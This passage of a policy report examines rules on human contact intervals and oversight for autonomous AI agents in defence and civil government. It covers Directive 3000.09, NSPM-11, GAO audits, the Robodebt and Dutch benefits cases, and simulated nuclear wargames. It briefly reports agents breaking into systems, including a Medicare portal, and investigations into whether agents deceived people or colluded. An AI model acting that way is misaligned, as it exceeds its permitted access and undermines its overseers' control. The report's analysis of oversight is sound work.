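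Payne mainly responds to the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models. He argues that a recognisable setting lets models draw on what they know about strategy, and that each model played both sides in much the same style. He also points out that identical prompts produced very different behaviour, so the setting can't have determined it. The best example is GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

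The reply is partly convincing. The rules clearly didn't force every model to escalate, and the differences between models under the same rules are probably real. But a shared prompt could still have pushed all three towards nuclear use by different amounts, so the 95% figure shouldn't be attributed to the models alone. Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes their separate effect uncertain. A stronger test would rerun each crisis with and without a deadline, and with a scoring rule that counts deaths as a loss.

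### What incident reports would settle

None of this evidence comes from a fielded military system. The agents in the incidents were running in training or tests, without the safeguards of public products, and most had been explicitly told to hack something. Payne's models faced fictional enemies, and he notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A system such as Agent Network may have tighter or looser limits than OpenAI's test environment, and outsiders can't infer its error rate from the Hugging Face incident or a simulated crisis. Much of the work of military agents is secret, so a lack of public reports about them isn't evidence that they behave well.

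Incident reports could fill some of this gap if they recorded the relevant facts. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether agents deceived people or colluded. It also wants investigators to try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take months and suggests a narrower first report so that basic facts come out sooner.

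When people contact an agent only periodically, each report should also give the contact interval, what the agent does by default if it hears nothing, and five times: when the conduct began, when software first flagged it, when a person understood it, when the agent stopped, and when the people affected heard. Better monitoring would help if most of the delay came before the first alert. If it came between the alert and the decision to stop, as in OpenAI's June warning, staff would need clearer authority to halt the work. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before anyone at Services Australia read the email, and a prompt message to the right address would have avoided 29 of them.

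Reports would also have to include work without incidents. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand agent-weeks but might be acceptable in a million if the agents were moving winter clothing. The UK institute published its total of 122 runs, so readers can at least calculate a rate. OpenAI has disclosed that its review covered billions of runs, but the documents tabled in Australia don't show how many of those involved an agent with a similar task, similar access and no one watching.

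## What defence rules require between contacts

Armed forces can write rules in advance for when an agent must stop, so that staff don't have to decide under pressure, as OpenAI's staff did in June. A rule helps with a weekly channel only if it applies on the days without contact, and with the supply agent only if it covers AI that isn't a weapon. The main American rules usually meet at most one of these conditions, and no published one is known to set a contact interval.

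### A directive about weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first US policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

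That standard doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claimed instead that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is true only if someone who activated the weapon days earlier counts as being in the loop.

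The directive only loosely limits how long a weapon may act alone. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum, so if a commander intends a weapon to hunt tanks in a valley for seven days, the timeframe is seven days. The glossary doesn't define "engagement", so it is unclear whether the limit covers days of searching or only the attack.

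One definition comes close to requiring contact. Operators of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must be able to step in and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A weapon with weekly contact could meet that definition only if it couldn't do unacceptable damage in a week. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the directive's senior review, such as those that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects. A base-defence weapon designed for weekly contact would lose that exemption.

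In the senior review, three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials check the design, the limits on time and area, the testing and the legal review. A later version needs a new review if it has substantially different algorithms, missions or targets that fall outside the approval. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

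Testing also has to show that staff can reprogram the weapon fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. This is a sensible demand for any system with periodic contact, but the directive doesn't define "timely". If staff learn of faults only at a weekly contact, a correction can take a week even if the reprogramming takes an hour.

### When a weapon loses its link

The directive mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", where it lists them among causes such as jamming, human error and coding mistakes. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense takes this to mean reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not never engaging targets. The directive therefore doesn't require a weapon to hold fire when it loses its link.

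Two other provisions fill part of this gap. A weapon that can't finish within the commander's limits on time and area must stop or request human input, and without a communications link it can only stop. The directive therefore has a default for lost contact, but it applies only when the weapon can't finish within those limits, so a weapon that loses contact within them may continue.

The directive's other provision exempts semi-autonomous drones, which attack only targets a person has chosen, from senior review. The exemption applies only if the drone has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself. A drone built to pick its own targets when jammed is therefore not exempt, even if an operator controls it most of the time.

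The directive most closely resembles delegation by commander's intent, with certification beforehand. It relies on the commander to recognise that the facts behind a seven-day authorisation may change on the second day.

### Agents that aren't weapons

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, autonomous cyber capabilities or any other autonomous system that isn't a weapon. That excludes a supply agent, any unarmed boats in the Army's plans for autonomous resupply, and Army Cyber Command's agents, including those in Project Griffin that are meant to respond to intruders. The command's daily check-in must therefore come from another rule or its own choice.

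Targeting software is harder to classify. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank them. But a network of agents that prepares options for many different weapons may not count as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, though he agrees that confusion over what "autonomous weapons" means has left a critical gap.

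Davidovic objects that an agent can decide a strike through its choice of evidence. CSIS's proposal would partly meet this objection by requiring senior officials to review such agents. The department maintains that Agent Network doesn't select targets, so it might still be exempt from review. No change to the definition of a weapon would cover the forty generators.

### The update that was due in September

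The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No updated text had become public by late 2026, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

The department may have issued an update without publishing it. If so, Congress should know, because a 2024 provision requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the update. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he described the 2023 text as deliberately adaptable to new technology.

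The memorandum is much broader than the directive and applies to all AI that the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies adopt. An American version of the supply agent would therefore fall under it. Such AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

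The supply agent might meet the definition on a generous reading, because the Monday officer can review the week's outcomes and correct the instructions. It would fail on a stricter reading, because some wrong shipments can't be recalled by Monday and nobody could have intervened earlier. The definition would be much more useful if it specified how soon after a fault a person must be able to act.

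Later guidance could set a contact interval. The memorandum ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120. A contact interval could therefore already exist in a document that the public can't read. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews of the directive and of each agency's guidance. This is a clear improvement on the ten years between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, but it may still be too slow. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months.

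The same memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 and the guidance based on it. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, summarises the older document as setting up governance frameworks for responsible use. The rescission took effect immediately, but officials had three months to write the new policy, so agencies may have had less guidance over the summer than before.

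Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI governance more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups the memorandum with an executive order on AI security and sees a more careful administration. The text supports both readings because it tells agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment and also to keep every system controllable. How carefully AI agents are governed between contacts will depend on the guidance that agencies write under the memorandum.

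### AI that initiates actions

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. The Pentagon hasn't released the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg has seen it. The Straits Times published an early version of Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions in today's systems. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

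A person who monitors an AI system that starts actions by itself is "on the loop". That could describe an operator who watches a screen all day or, arguably, an officer who reads a summary every Monday. The doctrine passages that Bloomberg quoted don't specify which kind of monitoring is meant. They do warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and they hold commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

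A later version of the report, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, includes the Pentagon's reply. An official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official also said that none of the department's AI selects or strikes targets by itself, extending an assurance the department had given about Agent Network. The Joint Staff described the revision as the result of a multi-year process.

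The reply is consistent with the doctrine because the official described current systems and the new chapter is about future ones. But the reply gives no assurance about future systems and covers only decisions that someone has classed as critical. The last public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one limits how long an AI system may act before a person checks on it.

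### What the auditors found

Outside weapons, the department's broadest commitment on monitoring is a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI. One encourages real-time monitoring, which a weekly channel could hardly provide. But the tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, pointed out that they are in a memo rather than a department instruction.

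GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the best public evidence of how far the department follows its own guidance. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Most reported taking at least first steps towards the tenets. But according to an NPR account published by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, four told GAO that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

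The 30% figure can't be used to estimate how much of the Pentagon's AI will run unmonitored. The survey covered fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported in February 2026, and GAO chose the cases instead of drawing them at random. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have decided who will monitor its system. But until the team knows, it can't design the system for a particular contact interval, and adding alerts, records and a safe default later is probably harder.

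The department's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such teams, had filled three of its ten posts in February. If those three people divided all their time equally among the 378 reported uses, each use would get about 14 hours a year. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

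The division's working council, where parts of the department share problems and solutions, also stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. Four components reported problems during the break that closer collaboration could have eased. When GAO reported, the council still had no charter setting how often it should meet, and GAO warned that the meetings could stop again.

ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing needs. Yet officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. By 22 October, only eight days after publication, the department had carried out neither recommendation, and it didn't answer when NPR asked for a date. Hegseth had argued in January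 that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". GAO counters that responsible practices speed up adoption because soldiers can trust the systems sooner.

### A rule that makes the agent wait

The department has already written a binding rule for AI that isn't a weapon. An instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

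This rule includes a default on silence, although it doesn't use the term. If an agent writes a safety-critical change on Tuesday and nobody reviews it until Monday, the change waits. The old software usually keeps working, so the delay tends to do little harm. A hospital short of blood has no such fallback, so the ministry couldn't simply copy the rule for supplies. The rule also applies to code that an agent writes, but a supply agent can send forty generators to the wrong battalion without changing any code.

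### Britain and Australia

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares several allies' standards. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication on AI (version 1.1, November 2024), requires "appropriate human oversight". A wider British policy document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care, and clear human responsibility.

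The British and NATO wording has the same strength and weakness as the American standard. "Appropriate" can apply to very different uses, so a weekly check might be appropriate for a supply of socks but negligent for a supply of blood. But none of these phrases specifies an interval, so someone still has to decide what is appropriate for each use.

Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. Proportionate controls could be a good basis for contact intervals, because a ministry could require more frequent contact where an agent can do more harm. However, according to The Cove's article, Australia hasn't yet published the operational standard that would put such principles into practice. Australian commanders who use an ally's targeting tool therefore work, in effect, to whatever standard the ally built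 into it.

The article also discusses Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of new weapons. Lawyers still debate whether decision-support software needs another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. With periodic contact, the model could change between two meetings. If a vendor replaced the supply agent's model on Wednesday, the officer reviewing its work on Monday would be judging two different systems, perhaps without knowing it. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review for a substantially changed weapon, but it has no equivalent requirement for agents that aren't weapons.

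The Cove's article proposes procedures that units could try immediately, such as requiring a second person's approval for high-risk strikes and giving the legal officer a list of questions. The procedures are designed for a commander with ninety seconds to decide, and they would need substantial changes to work for an agent that nobody contacts for a week.

### What Congress has asked for

Congress sets much of US defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By 31 January 2027, the committee must report to Congress on advanced AI, including AI agents, and propose guardrails that maintain appropriate human decision-making. It could recommend intervals between human contacts.

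Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee will achieve much unless Congress keeps up the pressure. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before it reports. It was supposed to exist by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed whether it did. The department doesn't have to announce it, so the lack of a public record isn't strong evidence of delay.

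The same act requires a team under the department's chief digital and AI officer to develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, and to assess all major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer users. The threshold is a particular problem for agents that act alone, because they need very few people. The supply agent affects every unit that draws on the depots, but only one officer answers its questions, so the ministry could easily count it as having one user.

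Congress also now requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues would also require a notice when the department extends a waiver beyond the expected duration, because the waiver could otherwise run for years without further scrutiny.

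The House and Senate drafts of the 2027 act go further on weapons. The House version would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates a use of force. For a weapon that runs for a week, the department would at least have to decide who is responsible on each day. The Senate version is more detailed. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement, but doesn't specify what that judgement involves. It would also require reports on incidents with autonomous weapons.

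Basumallik and colleagues report that both drafts also contain provisions on reporting AI incidents and on using AI agents "at scale and speed". The drafts were still proposals in July 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues thought the final text on autonomous weapons might differ substantially.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Scope | Contact requirement | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons with autonomous functions, but not cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or other AI | Commander's limits on time and area; beyond them, the weapon must stop or ask | Senior officials, who approve many systems twice; the Deputy Secretary can waive the review |
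| NSPM-11 (2026) | All AI that national security agencies adopt | People must be able to monitor and correct it; no time given | Heads of agencies |
| Joint targeting doctrine (2026) | Decisions about what to attack | "Human monitoring" of future systems; no interval made public | Commanders |
| Responsible AI tenets (2021) | The department's AI | Encourages real-time monitoring | Chief digital and AI officer oversees them, but they are only a memo |
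| Software instruction (2026) | Code that AI writes or changes | Human approval of safety-critical changes | Chief information officer and the department's components |
| Model assessment under the 2026 NDAA | Major AI systems with at least 500 users | None yet; framework due in June 2027 | Assessment team, which briefs Congress |
| JSP 936 (2024) | AI in British defence | "Appropriate human oversight" | Ministry of Defence |
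| Defence AI policy (2026) | AI in Australian defence | "Proportionate controls" | Department of Defence |

### What a rule on contact intervals would need

A useful rule would apply to any agent that can act without a person's approval for longer than a set time, perhaps an hour. It would apply whether or not the agent is a weapon, though that would affect how strict the limits are. It would also apply regardless of the number of users, since an agent with one supervisor may need the rule most.

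The rule would also have to define contact. Contact should count only if a person with authority to stop the agent has read a sample of its actions, without letting the agent choose the sample, and has confirmed that the agent may continue. An automatic signal that the software is running shouldn't count, and neither should a meeting at which the officer only answers the agent's questions.

A single maximum interval for all agents would be too long for some actions and needlessly short for others. It would be better to tie the interval to how long people can still reverse an action. If *T* is the contact interval, *m* the number of contacts it takes to notice a mistake, *d* the time until the correction takes effect, and *R* the period in which the action is still reversible, the rule could require

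mT + d ≤ R

The depot's recall period is three days, and a correction takes half a day to reach every lorry. The interval between meetings can therefore be up to 2.5 days if the officer notices mistakes at the first meeting, or up to 1.25 days if it takes two. If nobody can reverse an action, the recall period *R* is zero, so no interval is short enough.

Each delegation would also need a default rule for lost contact, so that a unit whose link is jammed knows which powers its agents keep and for how long. Someone would also need the authority to revoke the delegation between contacts. After a new model is introduced or the task changes substantially, the interval between contacts should return to a day or less until staff have checked the system's work, much as Directive 3000.09 requires a changed weapon to be reviewed again.

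The armed forces could publish the rule, including the formula, but keep the figures for each system secret, because an enemy who knew the intervals could time an attack for just after a contact.

Someone other than the unit that runs the agent would have to check compliance. Units could log every missed contact and, within a few days, report those that affected irreversible actions. The 30 days that Congress allows for notices of weapon waivers would be too long, because an agent contacted weekly could miss four contacts before anyone outside the unit heard about the first.

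## Civil government and errors that are corrected late

Civil agencies have used machines to make or prepare decisions for far longer than armed forces have used AI agents, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst results. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients without a legal basis. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. In both countries, people warned about the problem years before the government stopped it.

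### Robodebt

Many Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt estimated that income. The system took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, divided them evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department demanded repayment unless the person could prove that they hadn't under-reported.

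Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then lost the job and received benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The system would spread the earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and treat A$6,500 as unreported income. Some reviews went back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips several years old.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

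In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be lawful. A brief to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and claimed that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues from the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

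By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. The commission found that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It referred neither official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

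A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it. The government stopped only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful. In 2020, it reduced the affected debts to zero, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The scheme reached an average of about 1,900 new people a week. A weekly meeting could therefore have prevented most of the harm if those present had seen the 2014 legal advice and had the power to stop the scheme. How officials handled the warnings contributed much more to the long delay than how often they could have met.

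### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a risk model that learned from past cases to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully, including as an indicator in this model. Amnesty International later reported that the staff checking an application received no explanation for its high score, so they knew only that the model had rated it as high risk.

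The model was only part of the problem. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childminding agency. Under the tax authority's all-or-nothing rule, parents who couldn't show they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the whole year's benefit, so a gap of a few hundred euros could lead to a demand for thousands. People applied this rule, and it would have done great harm even without the model.

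The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, which makes at least €1.2 billion in total.

In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In its reply to a later inquiry, the cabinet recalled that the government had responded to an earlier one by calling the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government.

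That later inquiry covered anti-fraud policy from 1992 to 2021. The committee's report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, concluded that parliament, government and the courts had all been blind to people and to the law. In a speech on receiving the report, the speaker described warning signs that nobody had acted on and a fight that people had almost no chance of winning (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

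Appeals failed for opposite reasons in the two countries. The Australian tribunal rejected the averaging method, but its decisions didn't change the department's general practice. The Dutch court endorsed the rule for years, although it could have changed the general practice.

### What carries over to AI agents

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not an AI agent. The software applied a formula that people had written, in the same way every time. It didn't plan, choose tools or interpret unclear orders. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only produced scores. A ministry can't use either case to estimate how often an agent would misread "preparing to deploy".

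They do show how an automated process can repeat a mistake. One mistaken assumption produced hundreds of thousands of Australian debts without any official having to make the mistake again. In the same way, one misreading by the supply agent would affect every later shipment under the same line. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

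The people affected then had to suspect that an official letter was wrong, work out how the department had reached its figure, and collect evidence against it. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge pointed to the "profound asymmetry" in resources and information between the government and benefit recipients, many of them vulnerable. A battalion that receives no generators would be in a similar position on a smaller scale, because its quartermaster may assume the depot has run out and never learn that an agent put another unit first.

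An agent's errors could be even harder to discover. Anyone who knew the Robodebt formula could check a debt with a calculator, but an agent may produce different plans from the same request. A well-designed agent might, however, notice irregular earnings and ask for payslips, which a fixed formula could not do. The comparison is therefore a better reason to keep good records than to prefer old software.

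The Australian litigation also depended on such records. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Thousands of documents that became public had not been available to the claimants' lawyers. These documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored its illegality.

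### What civil rules now require

The United States, the European Union, Canada and Singapore have each written rules or guidance that could prevent a repeat. For a system that people review only occasionally, the most important questions are how often they must review it, whether a person must decide before it acts against someone, and whether the person affected can appeal.

The American rules for civil agencies are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace its approach to a decade of advocacy by academics, companies and campaign groups, which shaped an earlier memo under President Biden. M-25-21 replaced that memo but kept a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output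 is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that this includes AI that decides whether people keep their benefits.

Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. They must stop using any system that doesn't comply. The memo requires "periodic human review" only "where feasible" and sets no interval for it. It requires oversight suited to the use but doesn't require a person to approve each adverse decision. Affected people should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The memo states that it creates no rights for the public, so anyone whose appeal an agency refuses must rely on some other law.

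An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices if following them would increase risks or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. Small, temporary pilot projects are also exempt, and a first trial of an agent could easily qualify as one, but agencies must still apply the practices to pilots where practicable.

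Robodebt would probably fall outside M-25-21, because the memo doesn't treat software that only follows human-written rules as AI. An American supply agent might be covered. The memo excludes national security systems, but many routine business applications, including logistics, don't legally count as such systems. An agent that allocates medical supplies could then count as high-impact because its decisions affect human health.

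Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The article sets no review interval. It generally doesn't require a person to make the decision, though two people must confirm most matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Another article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but not a new right of appeal.

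The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the supply agent even then.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to requiring human involvement before an adverse decision. It also covers rule-based software, so it would have applied to a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt. Departments must assign each system one of four impact levels, based partly on how long its effects last and how easily they can be reversed. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must monitor results on a schedule they set themselves. They must also tell people about any existing ways to challenge a decision.

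Of the four, only Singapore's framework was written specifically for agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as guidance for all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a mix of technical and other measures. These include limits on an agent's autonomy and on its access to tools and data, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. Organisations should also define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions. These checkpoints are similar to the permissions and escalation rules in the supply agent's delegation, but each organisation chooses its own.

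| Rule | Review interval | Person before an adverse decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (United States) | "Periodic", with no figure | Not required | "When appropriate"; no new legal right |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | None | Only for most remote biometric matches | Not in this article |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Scheduled by each department | At the two highest impact levels | Departments must explain existing options |
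| Framework for agents (Singapore) | Left to each organisation | At checkpoints that the organisation chooses | No legal right, as it is only guidance |

An agency with weekly contact could comply with most of these rules, and an agency with monthly contact could in many cases too. Canada's final-decision rule is the main exception, because a high-impact decision would have to wait until a person could make it.

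The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) went further in some of its 57 recommendations. It called for a clear path to review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also called for a body with the power to audit automated systems. Another recommendation was that the social services department finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it hadn't.

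The Commission also recommended that flags marking a person as vulnerable should not expire automatically, and that the agency should contact the person before removing one. This qualifies the case for leases and expiry dates. An agent's authority should lapse if nobody renews it, but a protection for someone else should stay in place until a person has checked that it is no longer needed.

### Agents at work in civil agencies

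Civil governments have begun to use agents, though mostly for tasks where a person makes the request and receives the result. Ukraine launched Diia.AI, an assistant on its public services portal, in September 2025. Its first service was issuing income certificates to citizens who asked for them. The citizen sees the result within minutes, so they are likely to notice an error quickly.

In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration made AI agents available to all its staff for tasks such as managing meetings, reviewing products before they go on sale and preparing inspections. Use is voluntary, and the agency described human oversight as part of the design. It didn't publish a list of actions the agents may take without approval. That matters most in product reviews, where an agent can influence a decision by leaving something out of its summary of a long file, even if a scientist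 signs the decision.

Neither example is a public case of an agent that cuts someone's benefits and works alone for a week. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal belonged to OpenAI, so it wasn't a government deployment either. M-25-21 already requires most federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. If the inventory also listed each agent's permissions, the time between its scheduled human contacts, and what it does when no one responds, it would be much easier to see how far civil agencies have gone in letting agents act alone.

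### Whether refunds make errors reversible

One argument for late review is that most administrative errors involve money, which can be returned. An agency can cancel a debt or restore a benefit, but a military can't recall a missile after launch. If this is right, civil agencies can safely let AI agents act first and correct their mistakes on appeal.

Australia cancelled the debts and, as promised, repaid what it had collected. It paid about A$112 million more in a first settlement, which claimants received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share.

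But a refund leaves much of the harm uncompensated. The same settlement includes payments of up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and adds a category of claimants who became ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The Federal Court of Australia noted many documented deaths connected to these debts. The New Daily reports that some people went without food. The judge called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and said no sum could be adequate.

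Compensation has also been slow. The administrators expect to finish paying individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Correcting the error late was expensive for the government too. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

In the Dutch benefits affair, some families lost their homes or fell deeply into debt. Courts placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, though the figures don't show how many of those placements the affair caused. Even when compensation clears a family's debts, it can't restore the time a child spent away from home.

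Someone who receives a mistaken debt notice may sell a car, miss the rent or stop buying medicine within weeks, and a later refund may not reverse the harm. An engineer might still give the notice a score near zero in an irreversibility budget because it is easy to delete from a database. The score should instead reflect what people are likely to do while the notice stands, so it should rise with the contact interval.

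The argument is stronger where the sums are small, or where an agency takes nothing until it has resolved the dispute. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while it is under review. That would make more errors reversible in practice, but only for people who dispute the debt. Someone too ill or frightened to open the agency's letter would still lose money.

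A better default would let an agent approve a routine payment alone but require a person to confirm any decision to refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit. A mistaken payment would mainly cost the state money, as long as the agency didn't later demand it back from someone who had acted honestly. But if an agent stops a claim on Tuesday and an official doesn't look at it until Monday, a family may have nothing to live on for six days. The agency would therefore need to keep paying existing benefits during the wait and have someone available for urgent new claims.

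### What review and reversal rates would settle

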